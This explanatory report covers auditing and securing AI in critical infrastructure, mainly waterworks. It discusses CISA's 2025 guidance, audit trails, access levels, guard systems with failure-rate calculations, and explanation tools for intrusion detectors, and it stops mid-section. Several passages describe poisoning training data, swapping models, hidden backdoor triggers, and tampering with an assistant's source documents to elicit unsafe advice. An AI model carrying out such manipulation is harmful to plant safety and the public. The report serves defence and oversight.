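# Auditing and understanding AI systems in critical infrastructure as a matter of cybersecurity

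## What it means to audit an AI system, and why security depends on it

Critical infrastructure means the systems and services whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, payment systems and telephone networks. Their operators now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast equipment failures, watch networks for intruders, advise control-room staff and, in some places, act without waiting for a person. Auditing such a system means checking, using evidence and independently of its builders, what it did and whether it meets the requirements that apply to it. Auditing overlaps with cybersecurity because an operator that cannot check its AI cannot tell whether somebody has interfered with it.

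Operators run office IT, which handles e-mail, billing and records, and operational technology (OT), which measures and controls physical processes. In a waterworks, OT includes the sensors that read chlorine levels and the controllers that start pumps and open valves. An intruder in the billing system can steal data, but one who reaches the OT may be able to alter the water supply. Attackers increasingly target OT, according to *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing threat information.

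### Three kinds of AI in a waterworks

The guidance behind that notice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies. It focuses on predictive models, language models and agents.

A predictive model learns from past data to forecast a value or flag a deviation. In a water utility, it might use flow, temperature and turbidity (the cloudiness of the water) to recommend a chlorine dose. K-water already runs treatment plants with AI in South Korea, according to the American Water Works Association (AWWA). A manager there says the work used to depend heavily on people's experience and judgement.

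A large language model produces text in response to a written prompt. A utility might use one to find every mention of corrosion in years of field reports. Engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. If an answer misleads staff, an auditor who repeats the question may not get that answer again.

An AI agent plans and takes actions through software tools, with some independence from people. The utility DC Water uses one for clerical work. In AWWA's *An AI series* (2026), an executive there says an agent now handles outreach to lists of people from start to finish, where her team used to work through spreadsheets. *From chatbots to agents*, from the Dutch water research institute KWR, describes a demonstration closer to water operations. In this application, presented by a speaker from Amazon Web Services, agents monitor contamination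 in computer models of real distribution networks and propose how to isolate it.

### Auditability, explainability, transparency and assurance

Audit, auditability, transparency and explainability mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against pre-existing standards. Auditability is whatever in a system, and in the organisation around it, makes such an evaluation possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Transparency is how far the system's design, data, suppliers and operation are open to view. Explainability is how far a person can learn why the system gave a particular output.

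Suppose the chlorine model is a large neural network and the utility keeps an audit trail, with protected records of every reading the model received, every dose it recommended, the version of the model, and who accepted or overrode the advice and when. After an incident, an auditor can establish that the model recommended half the usual dose at ten past three, that the turbidity sensor had read zero for twenty minutes, and that the night shift accepted the advice. But even with complete logs, the auditor may never learn why the network gave the zero so much weight.

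If the utility replaced the neural network with a one-page formula in which the dose rises with flow and turbidity, anyone could see why it produced a given dose. But if the utility kept no record of readings and doses, nobody could find out afterwards which numbers went in, or whether someone changed a constant at midnight and changed it back at five. This system would be explained but unlogged, and it may well be the worse of the two for a security investigator. Transparency would not fix either system, because the neural network would remain unexplained even if the vendor published its design and training data, and the utility could publish its formula without logging anything.

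Assurance is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes it in terms of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, though Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* reports that organisations in Britain use the term inconsistently. A case for one use may not support another. For example, a utility might build a sound case for using the unexplained network to recommend doses, based on tests, a second sensor and a hard limit on the dose in the controller, but have no case for letting the network set the dose alone.

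A Dutch case shows that a system can be explainable and still need an audit. Verma and colleagues describe how the education agency DUO, between 2012 and 2023, supported its checks on student grants with simple rules based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Anyone who had the rules could have explained a score. After DUO gave them data and documentation, external auditors revealed that the rules disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. The government announced 61 million euros in compensation, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

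The chapter defines auditability and explainability as more separate than it later treats them. It says a system can be auditable even if no one can explain it, then lists the lack of explainability among the main technical barriers to auditing. Both can be true, depending on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can check records to see whether the utility kept its dose within limits and restricted access to the model. Without some understanding of how the model works, it is much harder to determine whether it will behave properly when the water differs from any it has handled before.

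The chapter also describes barriers that have little to do with mathematics. Developers treat documentation as optional and slow. Interviews with 35 auditors found that many tools exist, but not the support needed to hold anyone to account. Organisations struggle to put regulatory principles into practice. OT also lacks some of the standards needed for an audit, since CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly fit office IT. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to audit, because there is no fixed set of training data to examine.

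Most of the chapter's cases concern unfair treatment of people in courts, welfare offices and student finance. A security auditor must also allow for an adversary who changes the model and then edits the log. *AuditWeave* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence on AI-assisted work, therefore separates the question of what evidence informed a decision from the question of whether the record is intact. An auditor cannot reliably answer either question from a log that an intruder could rewrite, even if the log is complete.

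### Secrecy and inscrutability

A tool is opaque when its user cannot inspect how it works, and the remedy depends on the cause. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy by companies or states, by a lack of technical knowledge among the people looking, and by machine learning itself. An operator can address a lack of knowledge by training or hiring, but the other two causes need different remedies.

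In principle, operators can overcome a vendor's secrecy through a contract, because the vendor has the information and can hand it over. CISA urges operators to negotiate for explicit details of a product's AI features, a software bill of materials (a list of its components), disclosure of where the model runs, and notice whenever the vendor finds signs that its AI can give improper advice.

A contract cannot require a vendor to provide an explanation that nobody has. Even if the chlorine network's maker delivered every weight, the numbers set by training, the utility's engineers could not tell from them why the dose was low. Research on explainable AI aims to change this, but CISA calls it an open question whether the techniques would be adequate for OT. Asking a language model for its reasons is a poor substitute. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et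 al., 2024) cites evidence that the justifications such models give tend not to match how they reached the answer. Operators can therefore either choose a simpler model or use the opaque one with tests, limits and a manual fallback.

Operators who confuse these problems can lose money by paying for disclosure when they need understanding. Vendors can also exploit the confusion. When they say a model is too complex to explain, this is sometimes true, but sometimes it is a negotiating tactic. Verma and colleagues note that some organisations deliberately obscure their processes, models and data, and cite trade secrets to keep external auditors out.

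### Why security needs the evidence

Suppose the chlorine model's doses run low for a week. An intruder may have altered the sensor feed. Someone may have slipped false records into the data the vendor uses to retrain the model, an attack known as data poisoning. An update may have replaced the model with a different one. The river may have changed with the season, making the model less accurate because its training data included no water like this, a problem engineers call drift. Or the model may be working exactly as its makers intended and still be giving the wrong dose.

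In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list poisoning, substitution and drift among the possible causes of an AI incident, and insist that investigators also consider whether harm occurred without an attack. The central difficulty, they say, is that causes which call for different conclusions can look alike from outside. The right response depends on the cause. Drift calls for retraining on recent data, but if the cause was poisoning, that retraining could build the attacker's work into the next version.

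Operators detect tampering largely by comparison. CISA advises them to keep a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that they know when to restore from a backup. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, can do part of this for the model file. If the hash no longer matches the one recorded on the day of approval, the file has been swapped. The hash cannot reveal a fault or a trap that was already in the file on that day, and it does not check the sensors. Recovery depends on the same comparison, because the utility has to know which version was good, and when the trouble began, before it can go back to a good version.

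Logs also record who did what. CISA recommends logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from ordinary machine and user accounts. If an agent closes a valve under an engineer's login, the action is logged as the engineer's. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares such logs to aircraft flight recorders, which independent analysts can use to reconstruct events and assign responsibility. The survey adds that automatically gathered evidence is only an input to an audit, which still needs a scope, an independent auditor with authority, and a way to get faults fixed.

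Mistakes are also harder to fix when nobody can explain the AI. CISA lists longer recovery times and more complex troubleshooting among the effects. A utility that cannot find the cause of the low doses may have to operate manually until it does, or restore a system that might fail again the next night.

These are all reasons to record a lot, but the records create risks too. CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help someone plan a more targeted attack, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the most useful evidence may contain personal or proprietary material. The operator therefore has to protect the audit trail about as carefully as the system it describes. The operator also has to decide what to record before something goes wrong. For example, the full text that a language model received before it answered usually disappears with the request unless someone has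 arranged to keep it.

### Who does what

The board and chief executive decide whether AI should do a given job and how much risk the organisation will accept. The chief information security officer (CISO) brings the system into the ordinary security programme, with an inventory, access controls, logging and an incident plan. Engineers, who know how the water should behave, set the safe limits, check the model's advice against other instruments, and maintain the skill of running the plant without it. CISA wants leadership, technical specialists and security teams all involved in governing AI in OT, and wants people to be responsible for physical safety whatever tool they use.

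Internal audit checks whether the others did these things, and should not own the system it examines. But Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders seldom regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results outside. A regulator or an external auditor can provide that independence, but usually starts out knowing much less about the plant. Regulators also set minimum requirements. For example, the EU's AI Act will require automatic event logs in high-risk systems.

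The vendor builds the model, holds its internals and often controls its updates. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging. Developers should build the means to record inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning traces, and deployers, such as the utility, should configure the logging to their setting and protect it from tampering. The utility has little to configure if the developer hasn't built in the means to record. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping one coherent trail.

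### Black-box and white-box access

How much any of these parties can learn about a system depends on their access to it. Casper and colleagues take the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights and the activity they produce on a given input, and can train the model further. Casper and colleagues add outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

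"Grey-box" access has two meanings. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it in a forensic sense, for having a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's weights. A utility that rents its chlorine model will often have grey-box access in the forensic sense but only black-box access to the model itself.

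Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can line up its logs and show that its policy checks ran as configured, but it cannot inspect the model. The vendor can, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator sees the harmful outputs, but the vendor has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the firm's conclusions as medium confidence, the vendor's as high and the regulator's as low. Nobody has yet tested their framework on a body of real investigations, but a waterworks could plausibly face the same problem, in which the vendor often holds the evidence that best explains an incident and the organisation that first suffers the harm cannot get it.

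Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can do with queries alone, known as black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that queries can expose failures but cannot rule them out, since no one can try every input. Testing may never reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence of how the audited system would behave in practice. COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, gives some support to each side. Journalists who analysed its outcomes found that, among people who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white ones. The maker disputed the charge of bias, and outsiders could not inspect the formula to settle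 the argument.

These positions are less opposed than they sound, since a minimum requirement may not be sufficient. But black-box results stay faithful only while the model stays the same, and an operator often cannot tell whether it has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an observed behaviour and the exact version, configuration and data behind it.

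For now, utilities are unlikely to get the weights of a leading language model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even specialist outside auditors depend on the developer's discretion and often have only black-box access. Utilities can more realistically bargain for documentation, test results, notice of updates and complete logs, and the best time to do so is before signing a contract.

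## The 2025 international guidance on AI in industrial control systems

CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote it with seven other bodies: the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies list BP, several Australian infrastructure organisations and five technology firms (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) as contributors. All five firms sell security products, so they have some commercial interest in how operators interpret the advice.

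The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. An operator can still require a vendor to follow parts of it by writing them into a contract. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* lists it beside newer guidance on zero trust, the practice of continuously checking every user, device and connection because an intruder may already be inside. Guidance devoted to AI agents followed in 2026.

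The agencies set out four principles for operators. The first is to understand AI and its particular risks. The second is to consider how to use AI and whether a job needs it at all, since an established method may do the job with less trouble. The third is to set up governance and assurance, which includes assigning responsibilities, testing away from the live plant and auditing regularly. The fourth is to build oversight and failsafe measures into the AI and the OT around it. Most of the recommendations on auditability come under the fourth principle, but the demands on vendors come under the second.

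### Where AI sits in a plant

The agencies use the Purdue model to show where AI might be used. This long-established model arranges the equipment in an industrial network in levels by its distance from the physical process.

| Level | What is there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | Data for training models or spotting deviations |
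| 1 | Local controllers that run one piece of the process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including the screens that control-room staff use | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to control-room staff |
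| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes, and joint analysis of IT and OT data |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network. The level gives an auditor a rough idea of how much can happen between a wrong output and its effect. A bad forecast on the business network does not affect the water until somebody acts on it, while a model inside a local controller may act before anyone sees its output. For this reason, the agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control and want operators to limit its use without a person in the loop.

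Real installations don't always match the layout in the guidance. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents did not know whether another 26% could. An AI firm, a cloud host and an automation vendor may each supply part of such a system, and according to the survey report, no single party documents whether the whole system can send commands.

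The agencies' preferred design would make that easier to find out. The OT network pushes data out to the AI, and the AI has no persistent inbound access. If the link can physically carry data only outward, an auditor can establish from the wiring that the model cannot command a pump through that link, without knowing anything about the model.

### What operators should be able to see and switch off

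The agencies want operators to keep an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them. Operators can easily overlook the second group. For example, a pump controller that takes its schedule from an AI forecast contains no AI, but it will run the wrong schedule if the forecast is wrong. Operators can also acquire AI unintentionally, because some OT devices now have it built in. These devices may need an internet connection to work.

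The operator should log and monitor the inputs and outputs of everything in the inventory. Identifying the AI separately in those logs helps with compliance checks and forensic work, but if an engineer reads a recommended setting off one screen and types it into another, the control system will record the change as the engineer's. To reconstruct the decision, the operator also needs a record of the recommendation and of who accepted it.

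The agencies suggest that operators use contracts to get information they cannot see for themselves, including details of the AI features and notice of bad advice. They also suggest settling where the vendor keeps plant data, whether the vendor may train on that data, and whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor. Cloud contracts should cover the operator's ability to audit.

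The software bill of materials gives limited information about an AI system. The agencies note that its minimum elements are the same for AI as for any other software, so a vendor could presumably list every code library and leave out the model's training data. The G7's cybersecurity working group has discussed additional elements for AI. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the tools for such extended inventories as immature. It adds that knowing where a component came from, and that nobody has altered it, does not prove it will behave safely in a plant.

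Operators should also negotiate the conditions under which they can disable AI features, and keep control of the switch. A switch that exists only in the vendor's cloud doesn't give them that control. The switch can also help investigators. If chlorine levels recover when engineers turn off the dosing model and change nothing else, that is evidence about the cause that the logs might not contain.

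Finally, the operator should set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a set standard of performance or safety. The agencies give no figures. A waterworks might decide that if the model's dose differs from the dose given by a conventional formula by more than 20% for ten minutes, the controller will switch to the formula and alert staff. The waterworks would have to justify both figures and test that the changeover works.

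The plant also has to be able to run on its fallback. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) relays a SANS finding that only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. This suggests that switching to manual is a weak plan for an incident that takes a week to investigate. Many plants could presumably fall back on conventional automation instead, which is much easier, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 85% would be stuck without AI.

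### The generator example

The agencies illustrate their advice with an invented organisation whose industrial generator breaks down too often and costs too much to maintain. The organisation is considering an AI system that would detect potential failures 30 days in advance. For this, the organisation needs historical sensor readings and maintenance records, the ability to process large amounts of OT data in near real time, and reliable predictions.

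Its safety and security requirements already include some record-keeping. The operator must protect the collected data in storage and in transit, and log any access or change to it. Data collection must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must include enough context for staff to act on them. The project counts as a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%.

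These are reasonable business targets, but they are poor evidence of how well the model works. Downtime, for example, might fall because the operator hired a better mechanic. The goal was to detect failures 30 days ahead, and none of the targets measures how many the system detected that early. The agencies also single out an odd risk for the project, that staff might replace equipment prematurely. The operator bought the model to prevent generator breakdowns, and a failure the model misses leads to one.

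The agencies give better guidance on supervising such a system. The model has read-only access to OT data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. A separate statistical check flags predicted downtimes that fall outside the normal range. Staff monitor the model's performance on dashboards, ideally within the screens they already use. Specialists regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses, and network controls restrict where it can send data. The audit trail holds all the system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs.

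Suppose the generator fails in June without a warning. An auditor could see from this trail that the vibration readings had risen since April, that they reached the model, and that the model kept predicting normal service. If the recorded readings were flat while the machine was vibrating heavily, the auditor would suspect the sensor or the network instead. The statistical check might not have helped in either case, because a model that keeps predicting normal service produces no outliers.

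The auditor would still want to know whether the vendor had updated the model in May, but the agencies don't mention model versions in their description of the trail, or what staff did with each recommendation. They suggest elsewhere that operators feed recommendations from passive systems into their existing process for approving changes, which would normally record who approved or postponed the work. An operator copying the example should link that record to the trail.

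### Language models and explanations

The agencies' firmest warning is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety, so the warning applies to decisions such as whether a boiler may keep running at a given pressure. A utility could still use a language model to search its maintenance reports.

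It is harder to say what counts as making a decision. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose language-model assistant uses manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices to advise staff. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, causing the assistant to recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action. Someone accepts the recommendation because staff are short of time and tired of alarms, and it looks consistent with procedure. Formally, a person made the safety decision. An operator that takes the agencies' warning seriously would have to check how often staff reject the assistant's advice and whether they have any other source to compare it with.

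The agencies are less sure about explanation. They encourage operators to ask for AI outputs that include a record of how the system reached them, and to explore models people can understand, but they leave open whether explanation tools are adequate for OT. Applying such tools to intrusion detectors is one way to test them on real security data.

### Bounding the AI instead of understanding it

Some safety engineers would say that the operator is trying to understand the wrong component. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent much of their careers on the assurance of critical computer systems, contrast two approaches in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). People who want "trustworthy" AI try to gather enough evidence about the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability approach, which assumes that nobody can understand the model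 well enough and puts as little trust in it as possible. Simpler components surround the model and stop it from doing harm.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its case with the limits of testing. Suppose a waterworks wants to show that its dosing model makes a dangerous recommendation less than once in 10 million decisions. To claim this with 95% confidence, a standard statistical rule requires about 30 million consecutive decisions without a dangerous one. At one decision a minute, that takes 57 years, and the count restarts whenever the vendor changes the model. Engineers don't have to rely on testing alone for conventional software, because they can also examine how it works and reason about why it will not fail. The paper argues that they lack this kind of knowledge about AI, and should therefore treat it as an untrusted black box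 and aim for the safe use of AI rather than for safe AI.

A guard checks each action the AI proposes and can block it before it reaches the equipment. In the waterworks, the AI proposes a chlorine dose. The guard reads the flow from its own meter, calculates the highest and lowest acceptable doses, and checks how much the proposed dose differs from the last one. If the dose passes, it goes to the pump; otherwise the guard blocks it and the controller uses a conventional formula. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends similar checks between the AI and the controller, according to Help Net Security, including rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

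An operator can rely heavily on the guard only with independent assurance, meaning that people other than the AI's developers specify, build and check it, and can produce evidence that it blocks what it should. This is realistic when the guard is small enough. Engineers can inspect a few pages of conventional logic line by line, and can sometimes verify them by mathematical proof, but nobody can do either for a large neural network.

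This approach has several advantages in a plant. The guard blocks an excessive dose whether the cause is drift, poisoned training data, a substituted model or an honest mistake by the vendor. The vendor can keep its trade secrets and update its model every month without invalidating the assurance of the guard. Guards also suit plants better than roads. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car may need AI of its own just to perceive its surroundings, but a waterworks can measure flow and pressure with ordinary instruments.

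Guards work less well when nobody can specify what makes an output unsafe. Engineers can set a maximum chlorine dose, but it is much harder for them to define when a language model's summary of a maintenance history is dangerously incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such systems will probably require more AI, which brings back some of the original problem.

### When the guard and the AI fail together

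The attraction of a guard is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose the AI proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 decisions, and the guard misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through on any given decision is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

At one decision a minute, this is about one unsafe action every 19 years. The operator has made a fairly safe system from a model that goes wrong more than once a day, without needing to look inside the model.

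Now suppose that the guard and the AI share a flow meter. Once in 100,000 decisions the meter sticks at a wrong reading, the AI proposes a dose for the wrong flow, and the guard uses the same flow to calculate its limits and approves the dose. The total becomes

1/10,000,000 + 1/100,000 = 101/10,000,000,

or roughly one in 99,000. The result is about 100 times worse, and the waterworks can expect an unsafe dose every ten weeks or so. A better guard would hardly help. If engineers made it ten times more accurate, the first term would shrink to one in 100 million and the total would still be about one in 100,000. A second flow meter would do far more good.

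The multiplication goes wrong because engineers would probably estimate the guard's miss rate on a test bench, feeding the guard unsafe proposals while the instruments are working. The calculation needs the miss rate for cases where the AI has actually gone wrong, and the AI may go wrong precisely when the instruments do.

Separate instruments also don't guarantee that a model and its guard will fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses experiments in which separately developed versions of a program did not fail independently. Some situations are harder to handle than others, so if one version fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail too. For example, a flood that turns a river brown within an hour might take a dosing model outside its training data,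 and the engineers might also have forgotten to consider such a flood when they set the guard's limits.

The software that cleans up sensor readings can also fail. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in data about the aircraft's angle to the airflow. They use the case to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are diverse.

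Bloomfield and Rushby do not rely on multiplying the failure rates of an AI and a guard, because they see no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent. If the failures were independent, an AI and a guard that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together once in 100 million times.

There is a more careful way to do the sum. Littlewood and Rushby developed it from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is flawless, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either one can shut down the reactor. Instead of estimating how often the simple system fails, Littlewood and Rushby estimate the chance that it contains any dangerous flaw at all. They show that the chance of both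 systems failing on a given demand is no greater than

chance that the complex system fails × chance that the simple system has a flaw.

This holds because a simple system without flaws never fails on a demand, and the calculation pessimistically assumes that a flawed one fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple system has a flaw doesn't depend on the demand, so a demand that is hard for the complex system doesn't make such a flaw more likely.

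At the waterworks, if engineers put the chance of a dangerous flaw in the guard at one in 1,000, the bound is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. That is ten times weaker than the first answer, but it no longer depends on the AI and the guard failing independently. It does require the engineers to have specified the right limits and to have extraordinary confidence in the guard's design. The calculation also leaves out hardware failures, so the stuck flow meter needs separate treatment. An assessor's opinions of the two systems may also be connected. If the engineers misjudged the AI because they misunderstood the river, they have probably misjudged the guard as well. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, examines this difficulty.

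An operator that limits its AI with a guard therefore still has much to understand, mostly about the plant. Engineers need to trace every signal used by the AI and the guard back to an instrument, and identify the networks, power supplies, software libraries and maintenance contractors that the two share. They also need to know which conditions make the AI perform badly. They can learn some of this from a log of what the AI proposed and what the guard blocked, but they may need the vendor to tell them what the model was trained on. Finally, they need to know whether anyone who can update the AI can also change the guard's limits.

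Shared components are a more pressing problem when attacks are deliberate. A failure rate such as one in 100,000 describes accidents, but an intruder who finds the flow meter shared by the AI and the guard can falsify its readings, and will choose a moment when both fail together. For security, the list of shared components is probably more useful than the final probability.

The guard can also cause harm by intervening unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby note that adding a second system that can trigger a shutdown on its own reduces missed shutdowns but may increase unnecessary ones. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive, but it leaves the reactor in a safe state. A waterworks has no equivalent safe state, because water without chlorine is also dangerous. Nuclear engineers reduce this problem with several lines of defence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a sequence in which ordinary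 control comes first, a limitation system intervenes if the plant strays from normal operation, and shutdown is the last resort. The waterworks could likewise reduce a slightly excessive dose, switch to the formula if the proposals stay bad, and stop the supply only if an independent chlorine reading is dangerous.

Drift and sabotage could lead to the same veto, so the operator needs the audit trail to determine the cause, even when the guard works.

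### Research conditions and plant conditions

In an August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources on AI, security and critical infrastructure and kept 226. The review covers language models, agents and other general-purpose AI rather than small predictive models. They conclude that much AI-security research depends on conditions that operators don't have. Researchers can usually repeat an experiment offline, with a suitable dataset and a clearly bounded system. Operators run their systems continuously, get short windows for testing, depend on old equipment and closed vendor products, and can observe only part of what is happening.

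Researchers often assume they can inspect models and data, but operators frequently have little access to either. Experiments usually cover one bounded system, but a fault in a plant may spread through shared AI components or connections between IT and OT. Researchers may treat human oversight as a design feature, but staff need the authority and time to override a fast, opaque recommendation. Defenders also have to wait for approvals that don't exist in a laboratory, and they may lack people who know both AI and the plant.

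Thapa and colleagues also find a gap between principles and procedures, and the December guidance fits their description fairly well. The agencies tell operators to set thresholds and preserve human oversight, but not how to quarantine a model, what evidence to save first, or who may order the change to manual control.

One of the review's proposals would reveal such gaps. Researchers tend to report a detector's accuracy or speed. Thapa and colleagues would measure the total time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time people spend interpreting the alert and getting approval. If a detector raises an alarm in two seconds but the only engineer allowed to disable the AI can't be reached for 40 minutes, containment takes at least 40 minutes. Thapa and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help staff decide whether to trust a recommendation,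 override it or fall back.

A simple guard does well by these standards because it needs no access to the model's internals, no labelled attack data and no retraining. But the review also lists aggressive automated intervention among the things that make a defence hard to deploy, and a veto can be an intervention of this kind.

The review synthesises published work, which its authors coded using their own judgement. They did not measure conditions in plants. Their coverage is also uneven, with 157 sources assigned to new attack and defence capabilities but only 23 to the spread of failures between systems. They warn that these counts reflect what people have written about, not how often things happen.

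### Monitoring before AI

Robert Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that operators should monitor their OT before they add AI to it. He writes that too many organisations cannot find the root cause of an OT incident today, either because they rely on IT monitoring that doesn't cover OT or because they have invested too little to establish what happened, when or why. AI adds automated decisions to systems that these organisations already cannot monitor properly.

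Lee also asks what would happen if an AI vendor failed and its product suddenly became unavailable. He wants operators to document their AI dependencies, obtain continuity commitments and keep the ability to run without AI. This is close to the agencies' advice on reverting to non-AI control, but it covers the loss of a model that was working well.

His main figure comes from Dragos's own data, and Dragos sells OT monitoring. Organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with an industry-wide average of 42 days. Organisations that pay for comprehensive monitoring probably also have more staff and better-rehearsed plans, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference. The figure also covers ransomware, not AI failures.

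The case for doing things in Lee's order doesn't really depend on that figure. A waterworks that starts recording its OT on the day the dosing model goes live will have no record of how the plant behaved without the model, and so no baseline for the known good state that the agencies want operators to keep. If chlorine readings look strange six months later, its engineers will have trouble telling whether the AI changed the process or whether the river water changes this way every autumn. An operator could reasonably run a read-only model while it builds that record, since the model cannot alter the process directly, but giving the model control of the pumps would be much harder to justify.

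## Intrusion detectors that had learned the wrong thing

The December guidance leaves open whether explanation tools are good enough for OT. Researchers have used these tools to examine intrusion detectors, mostly on office networks and networks of small connected devices. Intrusion detectors are programs that watch network traffic and raise an alarm when it looks like an attack. Many use machine learning. Their developers train them on recorded traffic with labels such as "benign" or "port scan", then test them on recordings held back from training.

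A detector can score almost perfectly in a test without having learned anything about attacks. Suppose a supplier records a month of normal traffic at a waterworks and then stages some attacks from one laptop. A model that flags everything from that laptop will pass the test but miss an intruder who uses a different machine. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives an example from encrypted traffic, where a model can use only headers and timing because it cannot read the contents. Timestamps in the headers may identify a mobile app in one dataset, but this stops working when devices randomise the timestamps or turn them off.

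### How Trustee imitates a model

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presented Trustee, a tool that helps people find such shortcuts. Trustee builds a decision tree that imitates an opaque model through a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a server's largest reply exceeded 12,000 bytes. Engineers call such a tree a surrogate, and a person can read it if it is small enough.

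Trustee first records the model's answers on a dataset, normally the one used to train the model. In each round, it draws a random sample, 30% of the data in the suggested settings, and trains a decision tree on part of it to reproduce the model's answers. It then tests the tree on the rest of the sample. If the tree and the model disagree on a case, Trustee adds that case to the dataset again with the model's answer, so that later trees train on it more often. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that matches the model best and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most traffic. It repeats the whole process ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others.

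Trustee is designed for fidelity, meaning that the tree should give the same answers as the model, even wrong ones. If the detector misses an attack, a faithful tree misses it too. Jacobs and colleagues usually measure both fidelity and accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A detector's score falls when it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

Trustee only needs to query the model, so an operator with black-box access could in principle use it. The operator would also need data in the form the model accepts and someone who knows the network well, because Trustee can show that a model relies on a certain field, but a person has to decide whether that makes sense.

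### What the models relied on

Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models and describe four of them in detail.

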